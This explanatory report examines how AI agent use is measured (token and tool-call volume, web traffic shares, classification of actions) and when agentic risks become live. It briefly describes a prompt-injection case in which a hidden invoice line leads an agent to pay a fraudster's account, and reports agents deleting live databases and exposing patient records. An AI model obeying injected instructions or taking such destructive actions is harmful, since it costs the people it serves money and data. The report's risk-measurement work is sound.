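# Indicators of AI agent deployment and what they show about when agentic risks become live

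## What an indicator of live agent risk has to measure

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling an outside service or sending a message. An agent can change a file or a bank balance directly, whereas a plain chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. The harm agents can do therefore depends on both how capable they are and how people use them, and researchers and companies have started to measure that use. A deployment indicator is a repeated measurement of how people use agents in the world, while a capability evaluation tests what a model or agent can do under set conditions.

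*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for monitoring agents after release, because a test before release cannot cover what users do afterwards. Users fine-tune the model, connect it to new tools, or wrap it in software that helps it pursue longer goals, so two copies of one model can end up with quite different capabilities. The paper defines visibility as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them. It also counts agents that an organisation runs only for itself as deployed, which matters if banks or cloud companies build agents that outsiders never meet. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that visibility should be easier to achieve with agents than with human workers, since developers can make agents log everything they do, but finds that it remains limited.

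### From a request to an action

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to move Thursday's dentist appointment to next week and tell their manager. The software around the language model adds standing instructions and a description of the available tools, which here are a calendar, the dentist's booking page and an email account. It then splits the text into tokens, which are typically short words or pieces of longer ones. Language models read and write text as tokens, and providers measure usage in them.

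The model reads the tokens and writes new ones, starting with a tool call. A tool call is one request to an outside function, with the function's name and the details it needs (here, "read the calendar" and "Thursday"). The surrounding program runs the call and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes a second call, which looks up free slots at the dentist. A third call books a slot, a fourth sends the email, and the agent stops.

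The task took four tool calls and perhaps several thousand tokens, most of them for reading. Two of the calls changed nothing outside the agent. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of public agent tools, would class those two as perception and the other two as action. The user can undo the booking with a phone call, but nobody can unsend the email. An indicator that counts calls gives the email the same weight as the calendar check.

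Tools and permissions determine an agent's action space, the set of actions it can take. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, or provides a browser or code tool along with the credentials. Action space is separate from autonomy, the degree to which an agent works without human direction or approval. Stein attributes autonomy to how people configure the system. With the same tools, the dentist agent could ask for approval before each of its four calls or before none of them.

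Researchers disagree on what counts as an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, includes any AI system with tools that let it act. Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. In their view, a system is more agentic the more directly it acts in the world towards long-term goals and the less human help it has. A count of agents therefore depends on what the person counting chooses to include. For its outside customers, Anthropic avoids this problem by counting tool calls, but it then looks at each action in isolation and cannot see the sequence the action belonged to.

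### When a risk is live

A risk is live when agents capable of causing the harm are already in use, with the access they need to cause it and oversight too weak to prevent it. It helps to split this into five conditions: capability, access, autonomy, scale and weak oversight.

Suppose an agent handles a company's incoming invoices, and a fraudster hides an instruction in one of them to pay a different account (a trick known as prompt injection). If the agent can't get through the bank's payment screens, no money moves. If it has a tool for reading invoices but none for paying them, the worst outcome is a misleading summary. If it prepares payments and waits for approval, a person can stop the fraud, but only if they check the payment before approving it. Oversight can also work without an approval queue, for instance when the bank holds transfers to new accounts for a day and someone reads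 the alerts.

Scale is different because some risk is live without it. With only one such agent in use, one company can already lose one payment. The larger risk becomes live only when thousands of companies run the same agent, because the same hidden line then works on all of them.

A dormant risk is still dangerous because some of the conditions that keep it dormant can change very fast. Building a more capable model takes months, but someone can give an agent access to a bank account or switch off approvals in a minute.

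The conditions also have to occur in the same deployment, and separate statistics on each condition don't measure how often they do. Suppose half of all agents can make payments and half of all agents run without approval. The share that does both could be anything from zero to one half. If a share *a* of deployments meets one condition and a share *b* meets another, the overlap lies between *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of the two shares. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies accident researchers' Swiss cheese model to car crashes, in which a crash happens when the holes in the slices line up. Separate statistics are like a count of the holes in each slice, which is not enough to tell whether they line up.

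Anthropic has tried to measure two of the conditions together. It had Claude score 998,481 tool calls from its public API (which outside developers use to access its models) for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Only a few groups scored high on both. One of these, planting backdoors that steal access keys, averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest groups are security tests, but it cannot tell tests from real use, so even a joint measure doesn't show whether the harm could have happened.

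### Three kinds of harm

An agent can cause some harms with a single action. Stein cites agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 tool calls. A useful indicator for this kind of harm would measure how many irreversible actions go ahead without a check and how much damage each could do.

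Deliberate misuse requires a different indicator, one that shows who is using agents and for what, because one capable criminal with one agent may be enough to cause harm. Stein suggests watching whether tools with an obvious criminal use, such as password crackers, become widely used. Ordinary usage statistics are poor at catching misuse early, partly because of privacy protections. Anthropic's system, for example, drops any group of actions that too few customers perform, which would remove a rare and dangerous use from the data.

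Correlated failure occurs when many agents go wrong together. Chan and colleagues point to the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another's behaviour, and to the weaknesses that agents share when they run on the same model. Stein adds that financial agents could cause a bank run by all withdrawing money at once, but notes that structural risks of this kind were still mostly theoretical at the time of writing.

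A total count of agents or tool calls is useful for measuring the risk of correlated failure, because the damage grows with the number of agents that share a fault, though a breakdown by model would be more useful. The total is nearly useless for measuring the risk from a single irreversible act or a determined criminal, because harmless calls such as calendar lookups increase it without increasing either risk.

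Heavy industry made a similar mistake. Hopkins (2009) discusses an inquiry into the oil company BP. One of its main findings was that companies should not use personal injury figures to measure process safety, which is the prevention of accidents such as fires and explosions at a plant. The injury figures may have been accurate, but they described slips and falls.

### Validity, availability and resistance to gaming

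Validity is how closely a measure tracks what it is meant to represent. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers measure things like personality that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the concept to tests of language models and divides it into parts, two of which transfer well to deployment indicators. Content validity is whether the measure covers all the important aspects of the thing being measured. Discriminant validity is whether the measure stays the same when only something unrelated changes.

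*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses a scheme from Hanna Wallach and colleagues that makes it easier to see where an indicator loses validity. The scheme runs from a loose background concept to a precise version of it, then to an instrument, and then to the resulting measurements. For human oversight of agents, the precise version might be the share of tool calls with a person involved. Anthropic used Claude as the instrument, having it read each call in context, and measured 73%. Anthropic's staff checked the labels by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none, so the figure is an upper bound. That error comes from the instrument. The precise version of the concept has a separate problem, because a person can be involved without paying attention. A useful test for any indicator is to ask what could double the number other than a doubling of the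 thing it is meant to measure.

Availability covers who can obtain the measure, how often, how soon and at what cost. The test is whether someone with no stake in the number can get it soon enough to act on it. Anthropic could study its customers because it holds the records and chose to build the means to analyse them, but nobody outside the company can repeat the study, and it covers only one provider. Anyone can collect public data, but they tend to show less directly what agents do. For example, a researcher may be able to see that someone downloaded a tool, but not whether an agent ever called it. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns that what is easy to measure is rarely the same as what is important.

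Resistance to gaming is how hard it is for an interested party to raise or lower the measure without changing the thing being measured. To assess it, one can ask how much effort it would take to move the number by a tenth, and who would want to do so.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues arrived at a similar set of criteria for self-driving cars, saying that measures should be valid, feasible, reliable and non-manipulatable. Reliability can be treated as part of validity, because a measure that gives inconsistent results for the same thing cannot be very valid. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues also concluded that total miles driven have no relation to safety without more information on the conditions and on how often the car met a challenge. This is a reason to be cautious about using token counts to measure agent risk.

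### Goodhart's law and the cost of a forged unit

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Manheim quotes Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways a measure can fail to track its goal. Manheim had worked them out earlier with Scott Garrabrant, and each has a plausible version for AI agents. In the regressional case, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so a regulator who inspects the companies with the most tool calls will pick up some whose agents are merely inefficient. In the extremal case, the relation held in the normal range but breaks outside it, perhaps when agents mostly exchange messages with other agents. In the causal case, changing the measure does not change the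 goal. For example, a rule that a person must approve every action would raise the count of approvals, but Anthropic expects such rules to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In the adversarial case, somebody fakes the number.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that what happens to the correlation between a measure and the true goal as someone pushes the measure higher depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between them. If very large gaps are vanishingly rare, an extreme reading still mostly reflects the goal. If the gap has a long tail, extreme readings can come mainly from the gap, and pushing the measure further is then either useless for the goal (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (the strong form).

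Cheap forgery plausibly produces that long tail, because one person with a script can add a million false units overnight. The forging cost of a measure is the least an interested party must spend to add one unit without any change in the thing being measured. If the honest count is *H* and the forging cost is *c*, doubling the count costs *c* × *H*. For example, a hypothetical public register of 50,000 agents that charges one cent per entry would cost $500 to double. A hypothetical monthly total of ten trillion tokens, at $5 per million, would cost $50 million to double, and the forger would have to spend that again each month to keep it doubled.

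How hard it is to inflate a token total also depends on who is doing it. An outsider has to buy the extra tokens. The company that publishes the total could just report a larger number, though the chance of getting caught discourages it.

Companies can also have an incentive to keep an indicator low, as when regulators impose restrictions once it reaches a certain level. It then matters how hard it is to hide a unit of whatever the indicator counts. California, for example, requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, the moments when a human driver has to take over. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues point out that a safety driver might respond by taking over as rarely as possible, which would improve the figure without making the road safer. Manheim recommends imagining such tricks before adopting a metric, an exercise he calls pre-gaming.

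### Reading the number

Indicators with similar names can behave quite differently if one measures a stock and the other a flow. A stock is a total that has built up by some date, and a flow is an amount per day or month. The number of agent tools ever published is a stock, and it can keep rising after everyone has stopped using them. Monthly downloads of those tools are a flow. Someone faking the data would probably prefer to inflate a stock, because a false entry stays in the total until somebody removes it.

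A count and a share can move in opposite directions. If the irreversible share of tool calls fell from 0.8% to 0.4% while total calls grew tenfold, the share would look like progress even though there would be five times as many irreversible actions. Shares also depend on the unit being counted. Anthropic sampled individual tool calls, so a coding job with hundreds of small file edits counts far more in its percentages than a job that takes two calls.

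Averages hide the extreme cases, which matter most for a single catastrophic act. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Changes in these extremes can also be hard to interpret. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat from mid-January while the number of users doubled, and Anthropic suspects that the change in who was using the product explains part of the fall, so the most adventurous users may not have become any more cautious.

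The last distinction is between leading and lagging indicators. In the Energy Institute's *Performance indicators* (2011), a briefing note for industry, leading indicators give some measure of whether risk controls are adequate before there is a problem, and lagging indicators show how the controls performed once a problem occurred. For agents, lagging indicators would include deleted databases and stolen money. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues stress that precursors happen more often than accidents, so a meaningful sample builds up sooner. But a precursor is only worth counting if it does precede harm. Researchers have found a statistically significant link between human drivers' traffic violations and their later crashes. A similar link for agents, for example between switched-off approvals and actual damage, is plausible but still largely an assumption. IChemE, the professional body for chemical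 engineers, holds that leading metrics in its own field do not predict the future.

Eight leading indicators could help track agents in use. The brackets show which condition of a live risk each one relates to most directly.

- token and tool-call volume (scale)
- agents' share of web traffic (scale)
- payments started by agents (access, scale)
- registered and authenticated agent identities (scale, oversight)
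- the tools that agents can connect to (access)
- how long agents work on production tasks (autonomy)
- the share of AI use that is automation (autonomy)
- human review per agent action (oversight)

None of them measures capability directly, and for that an observer still needs capability evaluations.

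## Token and tool-call volume

Providers already count tokens for billing, so token volume is one of the easiest indicators to produce. Each request has an input count and an output count. The input is everything the model reads, including standing instructions, tool descriptions and the record of earlier steps. The output is everything it writes, including the reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Providers also store recently processed input in a cache so that the model doesn't have to process it again, and they report this cached input separately. *Trace as State* (2026), a paper on how models handle very long texts, reports usage in these categories and counts reasoning as output.

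These kinds of token differ a lot in price. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) puts output at four to eight times the price of input, and cached input costs far less than fresh input. A total token count gives cached input tokens the same weight as output tokens, which cost many times more.

### Telling agents from chat

Tokens from chatbots and agents look the same, so the traffic has to be sorted another way, such as by checking each request for tools. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single account, records whether a request offered the model any tools and whether the reply ended in a tool call. The second count is lower than the first because a model doesn't always use the tools it has. The second count also leaves out part of an agent's work. For example, the agent that moved the dentist appointment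 needed five requests, and the last one ended in an ordinary message.

Another way is to look for behaviour over several steps. OpenRouter now scores every API key (the credential that identifies a customer's program) on seven signals and labels it agentic, mixed or human. The signals include the rate of tool calls, the number of turns and the gaps between requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. This can identify agents that a single request would not reveal, but the label applies to the whole key. If a company runs a support chatbot and a coding agent on one key, all of its tokens get the same label, and a small change in behaviour could change the label for all of them.

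A company can also identify agent traffic by product. Anthropic makes Claude Code, so it knows that traffic from Claude Code comes from an agent, but it has no product label for traffic from agents its customers build.

### OpenRouter's study

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, focusing on the 13 months to November 2025. The researchers used metadata such as the time, the model, the token counts and whether the model called a tool, and never saw the text. To identify what people used the models for, OpenRouter ran an automatic classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and responses. It processed at most the first 1,000 characters, and only for customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount.

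Requests that ended in a tool call accounted for a growing share of tokens during 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues chart this share but don't give a year-end figure. The web version of the OpenRouter study adds that a spike in May came largely from one large account, so a single customer can visibly move the series.

Requests also became longer. The average input rose from around 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average output from about 150 to 400. Programming rose from roughly 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the period, and requests about code routinely had more than 20,000 input tokens.

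The evidence Aubakirova and colleagues present doesn't really support their conclusion that the median request is now part of an agent-like loop. The lengths they report are averages, and they attribute most of the growth to programming, while other categories stayed fairly flat. Growth concentrated in one category can quadruple the average while barely changing the median. OpenRouter's later labels also count against the conclusion. Agentic keys produced only 8% of its tokens in October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). Depending on the definition, agents were therefore either the new default on OpenRouter that autumn or the source of about 8% of its tokens.

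The study describes OpenRouter's data as representative of how people use language models, which seems doubtful. Isshiki, in *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超*, a Japanese article on the platform's growth, points out that a company using one model heavily may pay less by contracting directly with the provider. So OpenRouter probably misses many of the largest and steadiest deployments. Its traffic also leans towards open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These carried about 60% of its tokens by autumn 2026 but only 26% of spending, according to OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, and Assodigitale's *OpenRouter* (2026) notes that they tend to use more tokens than models from OpenAI or Anthropic. More than half of the open-weight tokens in the 2025 study went on roleplay. When people run open-weight models on their own machines, OpenRouter doesn't record the tokens.

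The study also comes from people with an interest in the result. They work at OpenRouter and at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter.

### The 2026 totals

In October 2026, agentic keys accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's 790 trillion tokens. OpenRouter (2026) put its weekly volume at 5 trillion tokens in late 2025, which suggests that agentic keys grew from roughly 2 trillion tokens a month to 600 trillion in a year. Volume from all other keys, including mixed ones, grew about ninefold.

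Google's API token totals combine chatbots, translation and agents, so growth in the totals isn't necessarily growth in agents. Google (2025) reported 7 billion tokens a minute through its API in autumn 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, gives nearly 32 billion a minute for October 2026, up 40% in three months.

Google also publishes a total for all of its consumer and developer products. This was 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in Google's *Q3 earnings call* of 2025, and over 3.2 quadrillion by May 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. The API's 7 billion tokens a minute came to about 300 trillion a month, less than a quarter of the 2025 total. The Decoder argued at the time that the total mostly reflected computing effort and was a poor measure of real usage.

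### One job, ten times the tokens

Even a total that covers only agents can grow much faster than the work they do. Suppose two agents each move the dentist appointment with the same tools and the same four tool calls. Both make five requests, and each request resends everything that has happened so far. If the starting text is *S* tokens long and each step adds *d* tokens, an agent that makes *n* tool calls reads this many tokens in total:

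(*n* + 1) × *S* + *d* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

Two agents book the same slot and send the same email, each in five requests. The first has 800 tokens of instructions, adds 300 at each step and writes 100 per request, so it reads 7,000 tokens and writes 500 in total. The second has 10,000 tokens of instructions because its developer was thorough, adds 2,000 at each step because it fetches whole web pages, and writes 1,000 per request because it reasons at length. It reads 70,000 tokens and writes 5,000, adding ten times as much as the first agent to total token volume.

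Longer jobs widen the gap because the formula contains the square of *n*. If the second agent's job took 40 tool calls, it would process about 2.1 million tokens, 28 times as many for ten times the calls.

Most of this is rereading. In the 40-call job, about 96% of the input would be text that the model had already processed and that the provider could take from its cache. Real agents seem to be similar. Tom's Hardware reports that 96% of the input to one consultancy's agents was old conversation, and that more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter came from cached prompts. (Assodigitale gave a lower figure of nearly 70%.)

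Caching complicates the comparison between agent and human token use. In August 2026, agents on OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans used 1.4 trillion, on a seven-day average. If 85% of the agents' tokens were cached, at most 1.1 trillion were uncached, which is fewer than the human total. Some of the human tokens were presumably cached too, so it isn't clear which group used more uncached tokens.

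Token counts also rise when users switch to models that reason for longer, even if agents do the same things. By late 2025, more than half of OpenRouter's tokens went through reasoning models, up from almost none at the start of the year.

Retries can make token volume fall as agents become more reliable. An agent that succeeds on half of its attempts, and starts again after each failure, needs two attempts per job on average. At a success rate of 80% it needs 1.25, which reduces its token use per job by more than a third.

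Falling prices encourage people to use tokens on work that wasn't worth paying for before. OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from about half a trillion tokens in January 2025 to 164 trillion in late September 2026, while the average price of a million tokens fell from $0.77 to $0.14. Multiplying volume by price gives weekly spending of about $0.4 million at the start and $23 million at the end, so spending grew around 60-fold while token volume grew around 330-fold. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid token use rose 39% in the latest four-week comparison, which ran to mid-November, while spending hardly changed.

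### Why tool calls are closer to action

A model can write a million tokens without changing anything outside the conversation. An agent changes things through its tools, so counting tool calls leaves out ordinary chat and isn't affected by how much the agent reads or reasons. The two dentist agents would each have a count of four.

Tool calls vary widely in what they do. One agent might email 10,000 customers with a single call that runs a script, while another makes 10,000 separate calls to send the same emails. The provider usually sees only the model's request for a tool, because the customer's program carries it out. OpenRouter's published measure weights each tool-calling request by its tokens, so a calendar check at the end of 20,000 tokens counts twenty times as much as a payment at the end of 1,000.

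Tool-call counts are more informative when the calls are classified. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API traffic of thousands of customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude scored the calls for risk, from 1 (no consequences if the action went wrong) to 10 (the action could cause substantial harm), and for autonomy, from low (the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions) to high (it seemed to be working independently). Anthropic relied on Claude's judgement and set no fixed criteria for each level, so the scores are more useful for comparing actions than as absolute measures.

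Most actions scored low on risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Automated checks on whether a computer system was still running scored 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, one of the highest autonomy scores.

Nearly 50% of the tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field had more than a few percent. If a coding job takes ten times as many calls as other jobs, coding could make up half of all calls but only one job in eleven. The breakdown is still useful because software is comparatively easy to test before anyone relies on it, so a shift towards medicine or finance would be worth noticing even if the total number of calls stayed the same.

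The finding that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible (such as emailing a customer) needs more caution. With almost a million calls, sampling error is tiny, but classification error could be large relative to so small a share. If Claude wrongly marked 0.5% of reversible calls as irreversible, the true share would be about 0.3%. If it made no such mistakes but missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6%. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but it could not read the customers' data because of privacy limits.

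Anthropic can't link the calls into sessions, so a thousand calls could come from one agent that worked all day or from a thousand agents that made one call each. Some harms also span several calls. Reading a customer list, compressing a file and uploading it to a server could each get a low risk score, although together they might be theft.

Because the sample doesn't separate tests from real use, Anthropic doesn't know whether anyone executed the cryptocurrency trades that Claude ordered. If security testing became more popular, the measured risk of agent use could rise while the danger to the public stayed the same or fell.

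### When employers reward token use

In early 2026 an employee at Meta built an internal leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which tracked token use across more than 85,000 staff and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to The Decoder, and some left agents running for hours to inflate their totals. That is 14 trillion tokens a week, more than half of what OpenRouter was handling for all its customers in late May. Meta told Fortune (2026) that the employee chose to take the leaderboard down, which happened two days after the news broke.

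In May, Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported a similar problem at Amazon, where employees were running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a usage leaderboard. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely describes developers at Microsoft and Salesforce who deliberately wasted tokens to meet usage targets.

These reports don't show how much of the total was padding. Employees have an obvious incentive to inflate the count, though, because their employer pays for the tokens, and some executives have strengthened that incentive. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

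This padding comes from agents that are running, unlike a number a company invents. An agent that someone leaves running overnight to waste tokens still has whatever access its owner gave it, and it can still delete the wrong file. Counting the extra tokens overstates how much useful work agents do, but some of the extra exposure to accidents is real.

### Judging the two counts

Token volume is a poor measure of how much agents do. Breaking it down by model is more useful for tracking correlated failure. In the week to 6 September 2026, five models carried about half of OpenRouter's 115 trillion tokens, according to figures Isshiki collected, and two of the five were versions of the same DeepSeek model. But free offers distort this breakdown and make it unstable. In late August, a free model from an undisclosed developer reportedly reached 17.5 trillion tokens a week within days of its release.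 Tool calls are a better measure of what agents do, especially when sorted by field and by whether the action can be undone.

Token data are easier to get than tool-call data. Anyone can look up OpenRouter's weekly token volume by model. Google also announces token totals, but it decides which ones and when. The detailed data on tool calls come from Anthropic's study of a single period, though Anthropic plans to extend the study.

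Token counts are also harder for outsiders to inflate than tool-call counts. At an average of $0.14 per million tokens, doubling OpenRouter's October total would cost about $110 million. At the same price, a million pointless tool calls using 1,000 tokens each would cost $140.

A company can easily hide agent activity from both token and tool-call counts. It can run an open-weight model on its own hardware, where no provider records its usage, or have its agents put hundreds of actions into one script that registers as a single call. If a regulator restricted companies above a certain number of tokens or tool calls, those with the most to hide could stay below the threshold without giving up any of their agents.

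## Agents' share of web traffic

Companies that deliver web traffic can count agents' visits to web pages, including visits by agents that run on their owners' hardware and so don't appear in a provider's token count. The best-known figures come from Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains. Requests for pages on those sites reach Cloudflare first, and it tries to identify the browser or program that sent each one before passing it on or blocking it.

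### Sorting the requests

The simplest evidence of what software sent a request is the user-agent string, a line of identifying text included in most requests. OpenAI's training crawler, for example, uses the name GPTBot. Anyone can copy that line, so Cloudflare also checks the network address. A request that carries the name GPTBot but comes from an address OpenAI doesn't use is probably a fake. Operators can also sign their requests cryptographically. Cloudflare (2025) accepts either kind of proof for its list of verified bots, and its staff approve each service by hand, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide*.

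Operators detect programs that hide their identity mainly by their behaviour. A crawler might open a thousand pages in a row at an even pace, while a person pauses and scrolls. *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that Fastly, another company that delivers web pages, sees steady crawler activity all day, while human traffic follows waking hours. Behaviour is not conclusive evidence, so operators probably count some automated traffic as human.

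Operators then sort automated traffic by purpose. A crawler collects pages in bulk to train a model or build a search index. A fetcher gets a page to help answer a question someone has just asked a chatbot. An agent carries out a task with several steps for a user, such as comparing flights or filling in a form. Fetchers and agents can be hard to tell apart. The agent that moved the dentist appointment would look like a fetcher as it read the booking page, until it submitted the form.

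Companies also classify AI traffic differently. The table compares the classes that Cloudflare (2026) introduced in July with those in *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) by HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots and fraud.

| What the program does | Cloudflare's class | HUMAN Security's class |
|---|---|---|
| Collects pages to train a model | Training | Training crawler |
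| Fetches a page to answer a user's question | Agent | AI scraper |
| Works through a site's pages and forms for a user | Agent | Agentic AI |
| Completes a purchase for a user | Transact | Agentic AI |

### The 57.5% figure

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced that bot traffic had exceeded human traffic for the first time, and attributed this to the growth of "agentic traffic". Bots made 57.5% of requests for web content. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Prince also said the date of the crossover was unclear because the data are "a bit messy".

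The 57.5% figure covers all bots, not just AI agents. Radar, Cloudflare's free public data service, defines bot traffic as any non-human traffic, including search engines, price scrapers, podcast apps, and programs that check whether a site is still running. Cloudflare itself has blurred this distinction. In its report *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear wrote that "agent traffic" had crossed a historic threshold, citing as evidence that more than half of traffic was non-human. HotHardware wrote that AI agents had overtaken humans as the primary users of the internet.

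Agents made up only a small part of bot traffic in Cloudflare's figures for 2025. On average over the year, people made 43.5% of requests for HTML pages, bots unrelated to AI made 47.9%, Google's crawler made 4.5%, and all other AI bots together made 4.2%, according to PPC Land. Agents' share was therefore at most 4.2%, and probably lower, because most AI crawling was for training.

The same averages cast doubt on the claim that bots had overtaken people for the first time. Bots of all kinds made about 56.6% of HTML requests in 2025, almost the share that Prince announced as a milestone the following June. In early June 2025, non-AI bots' share of requests was 25 percentage points higher than people's. Unless Cloudflare changed its method in between, bots were already making more requests than people in this series a year before the announcement.

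The bot share also depends on which requests are counted. Digital Applied's *AI Crawler & Bot Traffic 2026* (2026) specifies that the 57.5% covers requests for HTML, the documents that hold a page's text and layout. A person's browser also requests the page's images, fonts and scripts, which many bots skip. Across all types of content, bots made 34.8% of requests in June 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Radar's data. The two June figures are consistent if people generate about 2.5 times as many requests per HTML page as bots do. By the broader measure, the bot share was 35.5% in the third quarter, up from 30.1% a year earlier.

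Cloudflare's later statements don't give an agent share either. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (30 September 2026) puts automated traffic at more than half of the total and calls agents the fastest-growing part of automated traffic. Rzeczpospolita's *Maszyny zdominowały internet. Agentowa rewolucja AI zaśmieca sieć* reports a Cloudflare figure of over 1,700% growth in agent traffic in a year, at least an 18-fold rise, but doesn't give the starting level.

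Radar's breakdown of AI crawling by purpose comes closer. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.6% of AI crawling was for training and 3.7% was "user action", meaning visits in response to a user's request. Another 38.9% came from crawlers with mixed purposes, which can include agent use. Fetchers and agents together could therefore have made up between 3.7% and about 43% of AI crawling. User-action crawling grew more than 21-fold during 2025, but most of that growth was probably fetching, because Cloudflare found that it closely followed traffic from ChatGPT-User, the program that opens web pages when people ask ChatGPT questions.

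### Where the 7,851% comes from

Fortune (2026) reported in July that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown 7,851% in a year, or roughly 80-fold. The figure comes from HUMAN Security's report, which covers more than a quadrillion interactions on its customers' sites in 2025. HUMAN Security gives no starting volume and says only that 2024 volumes began from "a very low base". The company's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* (2026), written for people who buy security software, prints the percentage in large type on its opening page without mentioning the low base.

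The report's other figures allow a rough estimate of the base from which agent traffic grew. Training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic in 2025 and scrapers 31.9%, which leaves about 0.6% for agents. The breakdown by program gives the same total, with 0.4% from Perplexity's Comet browser and 0.2% from ChatGPT Agent. If the growth rate compares full years, agents made about one request in 2024 for every 13,000 AI-driven requests in 2025. Agents' share of AI-driven traffic had reached 1.7% by December 2025, and AI-driven traffic was only part of automated traffic.

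HUMAN Security measured a 597% rise in scraper traffic from January to December 2025, but describes the agents' growth as year over year. The two rates may therefore not cover the same period, although Fortune reported both increases as happening "over the same stretch".

The definition of an agent matters even more than the base. ChatGPT-User accounted for 31.8% of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN Security saw. Cloudflare would class it as an agent, but HUMAN Security doesn't. Counting it as an agent would raise HUMAN Security's agent share for 2025 from about 0.6% to about 32%, a more than 50-fold increase.

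Shrivastava reports that AI-related bot requests on Fastly's network rose by about 30% between January and May 2026, roughly 6.5 times as fast as human traffic. This total also includes crawlers and fetchers, so it doesn't measure how much agent traffic grew.

### The same ten tasks

Even a perfect count of agent requests would not be a count of what agents do. Suppose people make *H* requests and agents carry out *T* tasks, opening *p* pages for each. The agents' share of traffic is:

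*T* × *p* / (*H* + *T* × *p*)

If humans make 1,000 requests and agents carry out ten tasks, opening five pages for each, agents make 50 of 1,050 requests, or 4.8%. If the agents instead open 50 pages per task, perhaps because a new version compares more shops, they make 500 of 1,500 requests, or 33%, even though they still carry out ten tasks for the same users.

A chatbot could plausibly visit far more pages per task than a person does. Tastan Sevinc (2026) reports Prince's comparison, in which a person visits around five websites before buying something online, while a chatbot can compare thousands of pages. Prince used this to explain the growth in bot traffic, but it is also a reason not to interpret that growth as growth in tasks.

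Agents' share of traffic can also fall while their use grows, which would mislead anyone who tracked only the share. Agents might learn to find what they need in five pages per task instead of 50, while the number of tasks rises from ten to 40. If human traffic stayed the same, agents' share would fall from 33% to 17% even though they were doing four times as many tasks.

Refused requests also count as traffic. TechnologyChecker reports that 37% of crawler requests ended in an error, such as a refusal, in the third quarter of 2026, up from 14% a year earlier. If agents face similar refusals, their retries add to traffic as well as to token counts, so stricter blocking could raise agents' share.

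Measured growth in traffic also depends on which websites are counted. Cloudflare found that AI and search crawling grew by 18% between May 2024 and May 2025 on a fixed set of customers' sites, and by 48% when it included customers who joined during that time.

### Agents that websites can't see

Many agents work without opening a web page. An agent that reads a calendar or sends an email usually does so through an API, a direct connection between programs. Cloudflare sees some of these connections, but its annual review groups automated API requests by programming language, which doesn't show whether an AI model or an ordinary script sent them. An agent that moves files within a bank's own network may send nothing to the public web, even though it could do far more damage than one comparing hotel prices.

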